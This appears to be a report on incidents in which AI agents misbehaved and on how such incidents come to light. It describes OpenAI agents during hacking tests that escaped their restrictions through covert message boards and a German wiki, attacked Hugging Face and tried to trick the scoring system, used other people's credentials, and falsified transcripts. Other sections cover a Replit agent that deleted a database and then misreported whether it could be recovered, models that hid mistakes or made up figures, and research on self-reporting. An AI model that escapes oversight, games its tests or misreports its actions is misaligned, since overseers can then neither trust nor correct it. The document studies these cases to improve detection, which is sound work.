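Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet. On all three occasions, OpenAI's monitoring had allowed somebody to see what was happening. But in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents either did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance, although responders had identified it a week earlier.

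This may also explain why the contact in mid-July produced no result. By then, OpenAI had known for more than a week that its agents had taken over an internal server during a hacking test. Hugging Face had just described an intruder that appeared to use software built for security research. Someone who knew both facts might have asked whether they were connected, but the customer enquiry was about OpenAI's data, not its agents.

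Some of the earlier activity had affected Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents found six of its users' access credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But the agents had used other people's accounts without authorisation, and if this had been reported at the time, Hugging Face would have known how OpenAI's agents were behaving more than six weeks before the attack.

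OpenAI did report one problem quickly. On 6 July, a day after finding that the agents had taken over the internal server, it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw they had used. Companies have had a routine for reporting flaws to software makers for years, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for warning outsiders that its agents were looking for such flaws without permission.

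### Reconciling the three accounts

Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, have published accounts of the attack that cover different dates. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers 9 to 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11 to 13 July, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) starts on 8 July.

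| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 July, 02:28 UTC (first recovered action) | 8 July (agents reach the internet), 11 July (they compromise Hugging Face) | 8 July (main message board), 11 July (attack) |
| End | 13 July, 14:14 UTC (last recovered action) | 13 July | 13 July, when the period under review ended |
| Attacker | An autonomous agent driven by several OpenAI models | Agents running on two models | About 700 agents |
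| Purpose | To steal the test's solutions | To solve the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

The dates are compatible because Hugging Face's timeline includes the agents' preparations, which appear in records it recovered from an outside computing service the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face says the agents spent about two and a half days inside its own systems. Counting back from their last action, they would have entered in the early hours of 11 July. Time zones may explain part of the remaining difference, since it was still the evening of 8 July in San Francisco when the first action Hugging Face recorded took place.

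Accounts of the agents' purpose differ. Hugging Face saw that the intruder had opened five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests, and reasonably inferred that it wanted the answers. OpenAI also wrote on 21 July that the models had been looking for the solutions. METR, which could read what the agents had written while they worked, found that they had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. The agents wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had got those answers, so they aimed to learn how the system worked and trick it.

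The agents' purpose affects what the companies should fix. If the agents are trying to steal answers, moving the answers somewhere safer may be enough. If they are trying to trick the scoring system, that system and its records need protection too. The victim could not have learned the agents' purpose from its own logs, and OpenAI got it wrong in its first public account, which is a good reason to let companies correct early reports without embarrassment.

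### What METR could examine

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI planned for two days but invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' runs. By the end they had about 1,300, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

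OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own servers, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation. METR therefore did not examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June or why OpenAI took until 20 July to recognise its agents, and the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

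METR could not question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. It could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but had no direct access to them. To check how complete the data was, METR took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agents that had written them. From this it estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The records were not entirely reliable. Some agents tried to falsify their transcripts to hide cheating from the scoring system. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. It found no case of an agent successfully changing a log afterwards, but could not rule it out. By 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. Hugging Face's logs are valuable because they are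 a second record of the same attack, kept by a different company.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so METR had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR caught them making errors and found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

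OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the report. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. METR acknowledged that, when making judgement calls in drafting the report, it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stood by its findings.

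Some outsiders considered these terms too restrictive. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access, and would prefer dozens of independent investigators with as much time as they need (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage.

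The criticism of the scope is justified, since OpenAI excluded the questions most likely to embarrass it. That does not make the findings on the agents' behaviour wrong. METR published the scale of the agents' cooperation and their attempts to falsify records, both unflattering to OpenAI, and OpenAI provided much more data when METR pointed out gaps.

According to The Decoder, METR proposed in late July, shortly before it began work at OpenAI, that AI companies systematically log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations. This would help with reporting only if the investigators also examined how the company responded.

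### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German site about programming that hardly anyone was using by 2026. OpenAI's agents tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May, and first posted successfully on DseWiki on 24 May, according to tbreak. The agents appear to have been doing timed web-research tasks, and used the site to exchange answers and ways to get around their restrictions.

The wiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them. Business Today (2026) reports that he spent at least a few minutes on this every evening for six weeks, tens of hours in all. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. One agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that the backup would survive longer.

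The first person to notice was a volunteer who took the posts for spam. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can put a company's name in a username. Even if he had correctly guessed that OpenAI was involved, he would have needed to find someone there who would take seriously a complaint about a nearly abandoned wiki.

### How the researchers identified the agents

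After the Hugging Face attack, a small group of independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective began looking for other AI agents at large on the internet. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how the group asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted web access might still be able to post to. Its suggestions included early wikis, and it named the software that DseWiki uses.

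They published their findings on 4 September. Nolan reports that they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives a figure of 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names. The number of names is only a rough guide to the number of agents, because one agent can use several names.

TechSpot lists the evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI:

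| Evidence | Why it is not conclusive alone |
|---|---|
| Usernames that refer to OpenAI | An agent or a person can choose any name |
| Traffic from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Many other companies use Azure |
| Requests from ChatGPT to open pages on the wiki | A member of the public could have asked ChatGPT to open them |
| Visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns | They show that someone at OpenAI looked at the site, not who posted on it |

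The timing makes the last item more persuasive. Visitors from OpenAI's addresses came to the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' activity fell to zero the next day and stayed there except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI employees saw what was happening and shut the agents down. Each item has an innocent explanation, but it would be a strange coincidence if all of those explanations were true. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own after Reuters reported the story.

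Except for the usernames, this evidence would normally appear only in a website's visitor records, so researchers who could read just the public pages would have had a much weaker case.

### When OpenAI knew about the wiki

OpenAI has not disclosed when it learned about the wiki. The visits on 21 June suggest that some employees knew 75 days before the researchers published, although Reuters' sources said only that officials had known for weeks. Both could be true if the employees who stopped the agents did not tell the officials, or did not realise how much the agents had posted.

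If employees did stop the agents in June, OpenAI had another warning almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Both groups of agents had built message boards without permission and used them to help each other cheat.

Reuters also reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to examine its agents' activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI replied that it was false that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison points out that this denial is quite narrow. It leaves open whether anyone outside the legal team had discouraged one.

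Willison also finds it hard to see why OpenAI would try to cover up something anyone could read online. But nobody outside the company made the connection until long after the agents stopped posting, so keeping quiet might have worked.

Nolan reports that two Democratic representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that OpenAI refused to answer. OpenAI did report the wiki incident to the European Commission at some point, under the law discussed earlier. In its public statement, OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour. This is true, but a company does not need one to answer a direct question or write to a website's owner.

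### More sites, fewer answers

Within hours of the researchers' report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, found more sites. He gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he belongs to the volunteer group Swarmchasers, which had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September. One was a wiki for a high school chemistry class. By then, the original researchers had added ten sites to their report, while OpenAI had acknowledged only DseWiki.

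Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation. The volunteers can read what the agents wrote but usually cannot tell who was running them. Publicity also makes their method less reliable. Anyone can now read the agents' messages, so a prankster can copy their style, and another company's agents may pick it up from the same pages.

Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, has reported traces of agents on US government sites. Some of the activity could not be tied to any company. An agency that doesn't know which company is responsible can block the agents and repair its site, but it doesn't know whose logs to ask for or whether the same agents have visited other agencies.

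Public incident databases do not solve this problem. The OECD runs a monitor that compiles incidents from the news and describes them with AI. It has two entries for the same wiki incident. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) states that the incident began in May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. Both dates are wrong, and a researcher who counted the entries could conclude that agents had taken over the wiki in two different years.

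### Anthropic searches its own tests

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six with problems, from three incidents. At that rate, about one run in 23,500, a company that spot-checked 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including one with a problem, so a search on this scale needs software to select runs for people to read.

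The earliest incident dates from April. If Anthropic learned of it only through the review, the company could not have told the affected organisation until late July at the earliest, about three months later.

The review shows that a company can find a lot by searching its own records, but Anthropic decided to search only after a competitor's agents had attacked a well-known company. If it had searched every week, it could have found the April incident in April or early May.

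The review cannot establish that there were only three incidents. It covered only evaluations, so it could not find problems in training or in customers' use of the models. It also depended on what the logs contained and how well the search detected problems in them. OpenAI had to improve its own search methods after July before it could reliably find the kind of behaviour that had led to the Hugging Face attack.

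Reviewers can estimate how many bad runs they have missed by repeating the review with a different method. Suppose one search finds six bad runs, a second finds five, and three of these are the same. The second search found three of the first search's six, so it seems to catch about half of all bad runs. Since it found five, there are probably about ten in total. The two searches found eight between them, so both missed about two. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It works only if the methods are reasonably independent. If an agent has deleted the relevant part of its log, for example, both searches will miss the run and the estimate will be too low.

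Companies could publish this kind of estimate with their results. It would be more informative than the number of runs they searched, which sounds impressive but is little help in judging how many problems they missed.

### When a contractor runs the test

Google disclosed its case only after a newspaper asked about it. An outside evaluator was running the tests. AI companies often hire evaluators to test their models, which makes it less clear who should report an escape. Here the evaluator was the operator, because it ran the agent, and Google was the provider.

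The main reporting laws require the provider, or developer, to report incidents. An evaluator might discover that an agent it was testing has broken into somebody's server, then investigate for 20 days before telling the developer. If the incident qualifies under California's law, the developer has 15 days from its own discovery to report it, so a report made 35 days after the evaluator's discovery would be on time. The evaluator would not have broken any reporting rule.

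The victim would also have trouble finding the right company. The victim's logs would show the evaluator's servers, or a cloud service the evaluator rents, and might not include the developer's name. The evaluator may have signed a confidentiality agreement that prevents it from naming its client, and it has a commercial reason not to upset that client.

It makes sense for the evaluator, which has the logs and knows what the agent was doing, to tell the owner of the affected system and the developer at the same time. The developer should then report to the authorities and warn anyone else testing the same model. Contracts could require the first notice within 24 hours and exempt it from confidentiality. Without such a clause, each company can reasonably assume that the other will give notice.

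An evaluator can also publish its own account of an incident. METR cites an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber tests. The institute doesn't depend on fees from AI companies, so it may find publishing easier than a private contractor would.

### What outsiders need

Hugging Face and the German wiki's moderator both noticed the agents before anyone had explained what they were, but neither could identify the owner. AI companies could help by publishing the internet addresses that their test agents use, so that a website owner who saw one in the logs would know whom to contact.

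This would not have been enough at Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it through other companies' services. In such cases, it is better to compare evidence. Hugging Face could have sent AI companies digital fingerprints of the stolen credentials, which let two parties check whether they hold the same password without revealing it. An agent had posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on OpenAI's internal message board on 10 July, so a search there might well have found a match. If Hugging Face had sent the fingerprints on 13 July and OpenAI had searched the same day, they could have made the connection a week sooner.

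Someone also has to answer the message. The connection on 20 July came quickly because the two companies' security teams were already in contact and Hugging Face had recent evidence. The moderator of a dormant wiki has no such contacts. A shared address for reports about AI agents would help if it forwarded each report to all the large developers, since he would not have to guess which company to contact. The developers would have to search their records and reply even when they found nothing, because otherwise the lack of a reply would again have several possible explanations.

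Access to records is the hardest part, because logs contain trade secrets and other people's data. A victim needs to know only what the agent read, copied or changed on its systems, and whether the agent passed any of that to others. OpenAI's first public notice did not mention that its agents had used accounts on other services. A week later the company reported finding four such accounts connected with the attack and a few more from other tests, and said it was notifying the services' owners. It did not name the services, so their other customers could not check for themselves. An investigator with access to the full logs, like METR but with a wider scope, could confirm that the company had found and told everyone affected.

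Outsiders will still miss many incidents because they can see only the traces that agents leave in public. The researchers found the wiki because agents were using it to communicate. An agent that copies files from a private server leaves nothing for volunteers to find, and the server's owner may also miss it, as Services Australia did. So the number of agents found on old wikis is a poor guide to how many have broken into private systems.

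## AI systems that report on themselves

A *self-report* is a statement by an AI system about its own errors or rule-breaking. Because an agent's own record covers actions that outsiders never see, a self-report could alert the operator within seconds, but it comes from the system that has just failed. In tests and in real cases, AI systems have seldom volunteered their errors, though they disclose many more when asked.

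### The Replit agent's account

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's commercial coding agent. During a code freeze, when the agent had no permission to change anything, it deleted his company's live production database, which held thousands of entries. Gil reports in Gizmodo that the agent then tried to cover up the deletion.

Lemkin wanted to know whether he could get the data back. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. But the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that reverses database changes.

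A wrong answer about whether a deletion is permanent can do as much damage as the deletion. A user who believes the data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand and overwrite what a rollback would have saved. Fortune (2025) reports that when the agent said the data couldn't be recovered, Lemkin thought it had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options, but he couldn't tell which. The answer overstated the damage, so a false account doesn't always play an incident down.

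When Lemkin pressed the agent, it produced an admission, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment", had "panicked" and had run database commands without permission. An investigator can check the commands against the database's log and the permission against Lemkin's instructions, but cannot confirm the panic. A language model facing an angry user may produce the kind of explanation a person would give, so the claim of panic is a poor guide to what needs fixing.

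Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback feature and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. None of these measures depends on the agent accurately reporting what it did.

A year later, several developers reported that another released model, GPT-5.6, had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so its details need some caution, but here too users reported the problem.

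### What OpenAI's models left out

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. All six concern unreleased research models or training runs (Constantin 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). In three of them, the model's answer alone would have misled a reader. The details below come from ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

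| What the model did | What a user would have seen | When OpenAI discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes | An answer that did not mention the mistakes | 9 July |
| Used somebody else's access key to look for earnings figures, failed to find them and made them up | Figures that seemed to come from the requested source | 25 May |
| Found the right list of lakes, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it | A citation that looked like an outside source | 25 May |

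The first case involves the summaries a model writes when a long task exceeds the amount of text it can process at once. The model continues its work from the summary. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began adding instructions to these summaries. TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* reports that one instruction was to be open only if asked, and that others were to invent missing historical data. The concealment could therefore pass from one stage of a task to the next.

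OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra, a later model. The share of affected tasks could be higher than the share of affected summaries. If a task needs ten summaries and each has an independent 2.15% chance of containing such an instruction, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9785¹⁰, or about 20%. The real figure is probably lower, because the instructions are likely to cluster in certain tasks. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI also warned that its six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

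OpenAI's explanation is that misleading answers had earned higher rewards in training. If a grader gives a higher score to an answer that skips over a gap in the data, training will make such omissions more common, even without a plan to deceive anyone.

A monitoring system found the instructions on 9 July, 40 days after the training run ended. Under OpenAI's new framework, each published report will explain how the company discovered the behaviour. If OpenAI does this consistently, outsiders will be able to count how many incidents it discovered because the model disclosed them.

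The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap between what GPT-5.6 Sol recognized and what it disclosed. Forkast, a news site, reports that the model often left cheating out of its summaries for users, even though its internal reasoning called the conduct cheating. In 76% of the test runs in which it actively continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it. Better recognition of wrongdoing would not have led it to report the sabotage in those runs.

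### How confessions work

In December 2025 OpenAI published research on a method that asks for a self-report after every answer. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write what they call a *confession*. Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* outlines the procedure, and Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' reasons for it. The training works like this:

1. The model answers a question or carries out a task, and a grader rewards the result as usual.
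2. The model then writes a separate report on whether it broke any rules.
3. A second language model judges whether the report is accurate.
4. Training rewards the report only for its accuracy. The model keeps its reward for the task, whatever it admits.

The researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where a model can report its own misconduct and still keep what it gained. The US aviation reporting system works on a similar principle.

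The reward for the task and the reward for the confession have to be separate, as a simplified example shows. A model cheats on a task and earns one point. An accurate confession earns it another point, but so does a false denial if the judge believes it.

| Rule | Model admits cheating | Model denies it and the judge notices | Model denies it and the judge is fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission costs the task point | 1 | 1 | 2 |
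| Model keeps the task point | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Under the first rule, denial never earns less than admission and sometimes earns more. Under the second, admission is the better choice unless the judge is always fooled. The second rule also does not change the reward for cheating, so confession training makes misconduct easier to find but gives the model no reason to stop cheating.

If the judge wrongly accepts some types of denial, training will teach the model to produce them. The researchers argue that a reward for honesty alone is harder to exploit than an ordinary task reward. This is plausible because checking a report for accuracy is a narrower job than deciding whether a long piece of work is good.

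### Missed and false confessions

OpenAI tested the trained model in situations designed to make it misbehave, such as questions about obscure facts and problems with no solution. It confessed much more often than the ordinary version of GPT-5. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives figures for a test of hallucination (presenting invented facts as true). If these figures are shares of all the answers, 46.9% of answers contained neither a hallucination nor a confession.

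| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 46.9% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of its answers and confessed to 93% of those hallucinations (39.2 ÷ 42.1). But it also confessed falsely in 19% of the answers without hallucinations (11 ÷ 57.9), so about 78% of its confessions were correct. That share would be much lower in ordinary use, where a model makes fewer mistakes and has more chances to confess falsely.

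A confession cannot reveal a mistake the model does not recognise. The hospital's calendar agent recorded that it had removed duplicate bookings. If nothing in its records suggested that 140 of them were genuine, even an honest confession would have repeated the error. The Replit agent may also not have recognised that its claim about the rollback was wrong.

Another limitation is that a model confesses only after it has acted. VentureBeat suggests that a company could automatically send an answer to a person for review if the confession indicates a violation. This would work for a written answer that the company can hold back. If an agent deletes a database, its confession comes too late to prevent the deletion, although an early confession could still save some of the data. An agent that crashes halfway through a task will not confess at all.

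Companies could also undermine this method by using it to train away bad behaviour. The Center for AI Safety points out that retraining a model whenever it confesses to cheating selects both for not cheating and for cheating without confessing, so developers may end up with either. A company can still act on a confession without using it in training, for example by repairing the damage or restricting the agent's access.

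### Newer experiments

Confessions have to be requested, but Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested in *SecondChance* whether agents tell a user about an error without being asked. They collected errors that agents had made in earlier simulated tasks, restored each system to its state just after the error, and let 12 models continue from there.

In 38 of the cases, an agent was helping a simulated customer of a phone company or bank. For example, it might have switched on roaming for the wrong line and received a message that the change had succeeded. The models continued with one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action had been wrong, the location of that action, or a description of the error with guidance on repairing it.

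Without the repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs. None of the other 11 models did so in more than 6%, even when they knew which action had been wrong, so failure to notice the error can't fully explain why they didn't tell the customer. With the guidance, which included a reminder to explain the error, six models told the customer in more than 60% of their runs.

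Models that told the customer about the error did not necessarily fix it. With the guidance, one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, disclosed the error in 61% of its runs but never corrected it. Disclosure alone is still better than silence, because the customer can call the phone company and ask a person to switch off the roaming. A model can also appear to succeed without reporting an error. In a separate set of tasks involving personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

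These results depend on an AI judge's decisions about whether a model had disclosed the error, and nobody checked those particular decisions by hand. Each model also had only one run for each error and level of help. In most runs the model had inherited another model's mistake, though it saw the mistake as part of its own history. The experiment therefore partly tests how well one model reports another's errors, but it doesn't show what an agent would do if it saw a separate agent misbehave. A second agent may not report neutrally either. METR found that its AI analysts adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

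OpenAI's alignment blog describes another approach, called self-incrimination, which trains a model to call a tool named report_scheming() after it covertly misbehaves. Language models tend to continue familiar patterns, and attackers exploit this to get them to ignore their rules. The training uses the same tendency to make reporting the natural next step after misconduct. It does not try to make the model honest or change its goals, and the researchers think such a small habit is probably easier to instil than good behaviour in general.

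An agent could use a tool call to report misconduct while it is still working, whereas a confession comes at the end. However, the agent would have to learn to report kinds of misconduct that were not in its training, and it would not report innocent mistakes. Operators need reports of both, since an innocent mistake can also delete a database.

### One million runs

Even a good self-reporting system can produce mostly false reports. An operator's agents might complete one million runs in a month, of which 100 involve an incident. If the agents report 95% of the incidents and wrongly report 0.1% of the other runs, the operator receives 95 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of the reports are true. At half an hour per report, checking them all would take around 550 hours, the work of more than three full-time staff that month.

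The false-report rate matters so much because nearly all runs are uneventful. At the 19% rate in OpenAI's hallucination test, an operator with about a million uneventful runs would receive about 190,000 false reports. That test was about invented facts in answers to difficult questions, so the rate for routine work may be much lower, but operators should measure that rate before they rely on self-reports.

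The reports would be much easier to manage if software made a second check, comparing each one with the records of the system the agent was using, such as the number of bookings before and after the run. If this check confirmed 90% of the true reports and 1% of the false ones, staff would have about 86 true reports and 10 false ones to examine first. The check would miss about ten true reports, so the operator should keep the unconfirmed reports and examine a sample of them.

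The 95% reporting rate may also be an average of very different rates. In a more pessimistic example, 80 of the 100 incidents are ordinary mistakes and the model is concealing the other 20. It still reports 95% of the ordinary mistakes but only 20% of the concealed incidents. (In the UK sabotage tests, it disclosed at most 24%.)

| | Ordinary mistakes | Concealed incidents | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
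| Number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reporting rate | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Reported | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Missed | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The overall reporting rate falls only from 95% to 80%, but 16 of the 20 missed incidents are now concealed ones. The operator would learn about most of its agents' mistakes but very little about their deceptions. This could happen even at an average of 95%, if the model reported none of the five incidents it was concealing and all 95 of the others.

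An average over different models can also hide large differences between them. When Dokme and colleagues tested models without repair guidance, the average disclosure rate was at most 12%, although one model disclosed 74% of the errors and 11 disclosed almost none. A company that publishes a self-reporting rate should give separate figures for each model, and for honest mistakes and deliberate concealment. The rate for concealment is harder to measure, because researchers first have to produce or find cases of it, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

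### Should an AI system contact the authorities?

An agent with an email account could also send its report to the police, a regulator or a journalist. Anthropic saw this in 2025 when it tested Claude Opus 4, and described it in the model's system card. When testers gave the model tools, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and instructions to act boldly, it frequently locked the users out of systems or emailed the media and law enforcement. In one invented case, it wrote to US regulators about falsified data from a drug trial.

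These tests involved wrongdoing by people, not the model's own errors, but an agent could use the same route to report that its operator was hiding an AI incident. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, a later test that gives agents evidence of great harm and counts how often they contact government authorities or the media. Because the test supplies the evidence, it can't show how often an agent would wrongly accuse someone in real life.

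A direct alert would be most useful when the organisation itself has failed, as at Cruise. Unlike the employees who knew about the dragging, an agent with access to the same files would have had no career to protect. It could also send its alert at night or at a weekend, before anyone could delete the logs. Regulators now depend heavily on companies to report their own incidents, and an alert from inside a company's systems would give them another source.

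But the error rates above are a serious problem. An operator that receives 1,000 false reports loses some staff time, while police who receive 1,000 false accusations may search homes or freeze bank accounts. An agent often has only part of the evidence, so a payment may look like a bribe if the agent has no access to the contract behind it.

Alerts would also be easy to manipulate. Hidden text like that in the housing association's invoice could lead an agent to accuse an innocent company, or to flood a regulator with false reports just before a real attack.

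Privacy is harder to repair after a mistake. An agent at a hospital might send a journalist patients' records to make its accusation credible, and the hospital could not get them back. If nobody had authorised the agent to send them, the alert would itself be an incident.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it has exhausted other options. But Anthropic wants Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement is not good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm and society has not made arrangements for such reports. Claude may still object, refuse to continue or use an authorised reporting channel.

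This seems the right policy for now, but it leaves a gap when the people who control the approved channel are hiding the incident. A company could narrow the gap by sending a copy of every alert to someone outside the management line, such as an external auditor. The alert could be a fixed form with the time, system, action and number of records affected, and no attachments. The auditor could ask to see the evidence, and a false or manipulated alert would expose much less private information than one with the evidence attached.

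### Opening and closing an investigation

An operator should investigate a self-report if it describes something that staff can check, such as a deletion at a particular time. If the possible harm is serious, the operator should first secure the logs and limit the agent's access, even though the report is probably false, because both steps take little effort and are easy to reverse. A vague report of a possible minor error can wait until there is other evidence of it.

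Opening an internal investigation does not necessarily start the reporting clock. In Illinois, the clock starts when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A self-report with a 9% chance of being true would hardly support that belief, but one that matched the database's log probably would. If a rule for agents counted unverified allegations, as the US crash-reporting order does, the clock could start 1,095 times in the example above, and companies might turn off self-reporting.

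The lack of a self-report is much weaker evidence than a self-report. Suppose a database has disappeared, and an agent and a faulty script are equally likely to have deleted it. The agent has reported nothing. If agents report 95% of such incidents, its silence reduces the probability that it was responsible from 50% to about 5%. If the agent may be concealing its actions and agents report only 20% of incidents in such cases, the probability falls only to about 44%. The investigator doesn't know which rate applies, because that depends on whether the agent is concealing something.

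A drop in self-reports over time is also ambiguous. METR (2026) found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were easy to see, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught them and would probably catch worse behaviour too. But The Decoder quotes METR's warning that if future models showed far fewer such problems, it might worry that they had learned to avoid detection. An operator whose agents suddenly stop reporting errors after an update should look for the reason before assuming that they are making fewer errors.

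Operators can look for unreported incidents using signs that the agent does not control. In another experiment, OpenAI had AI judges examine past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain misaligned behaviour. This method can catch mistakes that the model never recognised, but it will miss those that the user hasn't noticed either. Before closing a case, somebody should check the affected system itself, as Lemkin did when he tried the rollback that his agent had said was impossible.

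## Outages that disabled their own reporting

An agent's self-report is unreliable partly because the fault that caused the incident may also affect the report. Ordinary technology has the same weakness. In a *common-cause failure*, one fault can disable both a service and the status page, alarms or phones that people would use to report the failure. Amazon and the phone companies Rogers, in Canada, and Optus, in Australia, have all had outages of this kind in services used by the public. None of these outages involved AI.

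### Amazon's status page

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents storage and computing power to other companies. On 28 February 2017, its staff were investigating a slow billing process for S3, its storage service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) reports that at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an employee ran a command to remove a few servers but got one of the inputs wrong and removed too many. The two parts of S3 that record where files are and find room for new ones then needed a complete restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 in Northern Virginia could not serve any requests until 12:26 p.m. and was not back to normal until 1:54 p.m.

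AWS lists the status of each service on a public dashboard. Staff updated it through a console that depended on S3, so for the first two hours of the outage they couldn't change the status of any individual service and instead used Twitter and a banner on the dashboard. eWeek's *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash* reports that the dashboard became accurate once S3 was running again. By AWS's account, however, staff could update it from 11:37 a.m., 49 minutes before S3 served any requests, which suggests they found a way around the dependency.

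AWS then changed the console to run across several regions, but the company had similar trouble on 7 December 2021. AWS (2021) explains that an automated attempt to add capacity caused a surge of traffic, which overwhelmed the devices connecting its internal network to its main one. The congestion interfered with switching the dashboard to its standby in another region. Dashboard updates were working by 8:22 a.m., 52 minutes after the trouble began. The support centre also relied on the internal network, so customers had difficulty opening support cases for nearly seven hours.

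The congestion also cut off the live monitoring data that AWS's engineers needed to find the cause, so they had to work from logs. Customers had trouble diagnosing problems in their own applications because the monitoring service that AWS sells them was delayed too. A standby in another region is useful only if staff can still switch to it during the failure, and customer monitoring that runs on AWS can fail when AWS does.

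### Rogers staff lose their phones

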